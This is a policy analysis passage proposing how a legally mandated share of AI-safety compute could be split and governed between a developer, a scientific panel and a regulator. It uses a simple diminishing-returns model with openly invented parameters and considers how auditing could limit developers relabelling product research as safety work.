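Suppose a mandated safety share comes to 100 units of compute, and the law gives 50 to work that the developer chooses and must publish, 30 to a scientific panel's open call, and 20 to questions from the regulator. The five decisions could fall as follows:

| Decision | Developer's 50 units | Panel's 30 units | Regulator's 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety research | regulator writes the definition, auditor applies it | regulator writes the definition, panel applies it | regulator |
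| Which questions have priority | developer | panel, under a few broad headings | regulator |
| Which projects run | developer | panel | external grantmaker |
| Who does the work | developer's staff | winning applicants | teams the grantmaker selects |
| What to publish or stop | developer publishes and may stop a project, auditor rules on secrecy | researchers publish, a separate committee may stop a project, auditor rules on secrecy | researchers publish, grantmaker may stop a project, auditor rules on secrecy |

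The regulator sets questions for its own slice but doesn't choose between teams, because judging proposals takes expertise it may lack. The separate committee for the panel's slice is modeled on the Health Effects Institute, where the people who choose a study don't judge its results. One auditor rules on secrecy for all three slices, so a developer can't get a more lenient answer by moving a project from one slice to another. Outside teams that need an unreleased model would need a legal right of access to it. Otherwise the developer would in effect control all 100 units.

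The best split depends on how much useful work each slice produces. Let u be the fraction of a slice that goes to useful safety research, and k a measure of how much good research that chooser can find. Assume that returns diminish, so four times as much useful work is worth only twice as much. A slice of x units is then worth:

√(k × u × x)

The total is highest when each slice is proportional to its k × u, because one more unit would then add the same value in any of the three. These starting values are invented to make 50, 30 and 20 the best split:

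- developer: k = 62.5 and u = 0.8, since it relabels 20% of its slice from product research
- panel: k = 50 and u = 0.6
- regulator: k = 40 and u = 0.5, since half of its questions turn out to be useful

If the regulator loses its best staff, u for its slice might fall to 0.25. If the developer finds better ways to disguise product research, it might relabel 50% of its slice, which lowers its u to 0.5. The best split then changes:

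| Situation | Developer | Panel | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Regulator's competence falls | 56 | 33 | 11 |
| Developer relabels more | 38 | 37 | 25 |
| Both | 44 | 42 | 14 |

In the second row, the weaker regulator gives up about nine units, and about six of them go to the developer. But the regulator also writes the definition that limits relabelling in the developer's slice. A less competent regulator will probably write a worse definition, and relabelling will rise too. The last row is then the better guide, and there the panel gains units from both the regulator and the developer. This assumes the panel stays competent when its slice grows from 30 to 42, which could be difficult in a field with so few independent reviewers.

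Overhead could justify fewer slices. If every slice takes the same fixed number of units to run, closing the weaker regulator's slice in the second row would be worthwhile only if that overhead were above about nine units, which seems high. But the square root in the formula makes the first few units in any slice very valuable, so it overstates the case for small slices.

Adjusting the split would require measuring these quantities. An auditor could estimate relabelling from a random sample of projects, as Dean and Larsen suggest for compute disclosures. Thirty projects would be enough to distinguish a relabelling rate of 20% from one of 50%, but not from one of 30%. A rough test of the regulator's choices is how many of the answers it paid for were used in a decision within two years. Neither the developer nor the regulator should do the scoring, since each would gain units from a good result.

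The changes should also be small and follow a published formula. If developers expected a much larger slice next year, they would have reason to save their best projects until then, as Britain's energy companies may have done before the new price control.
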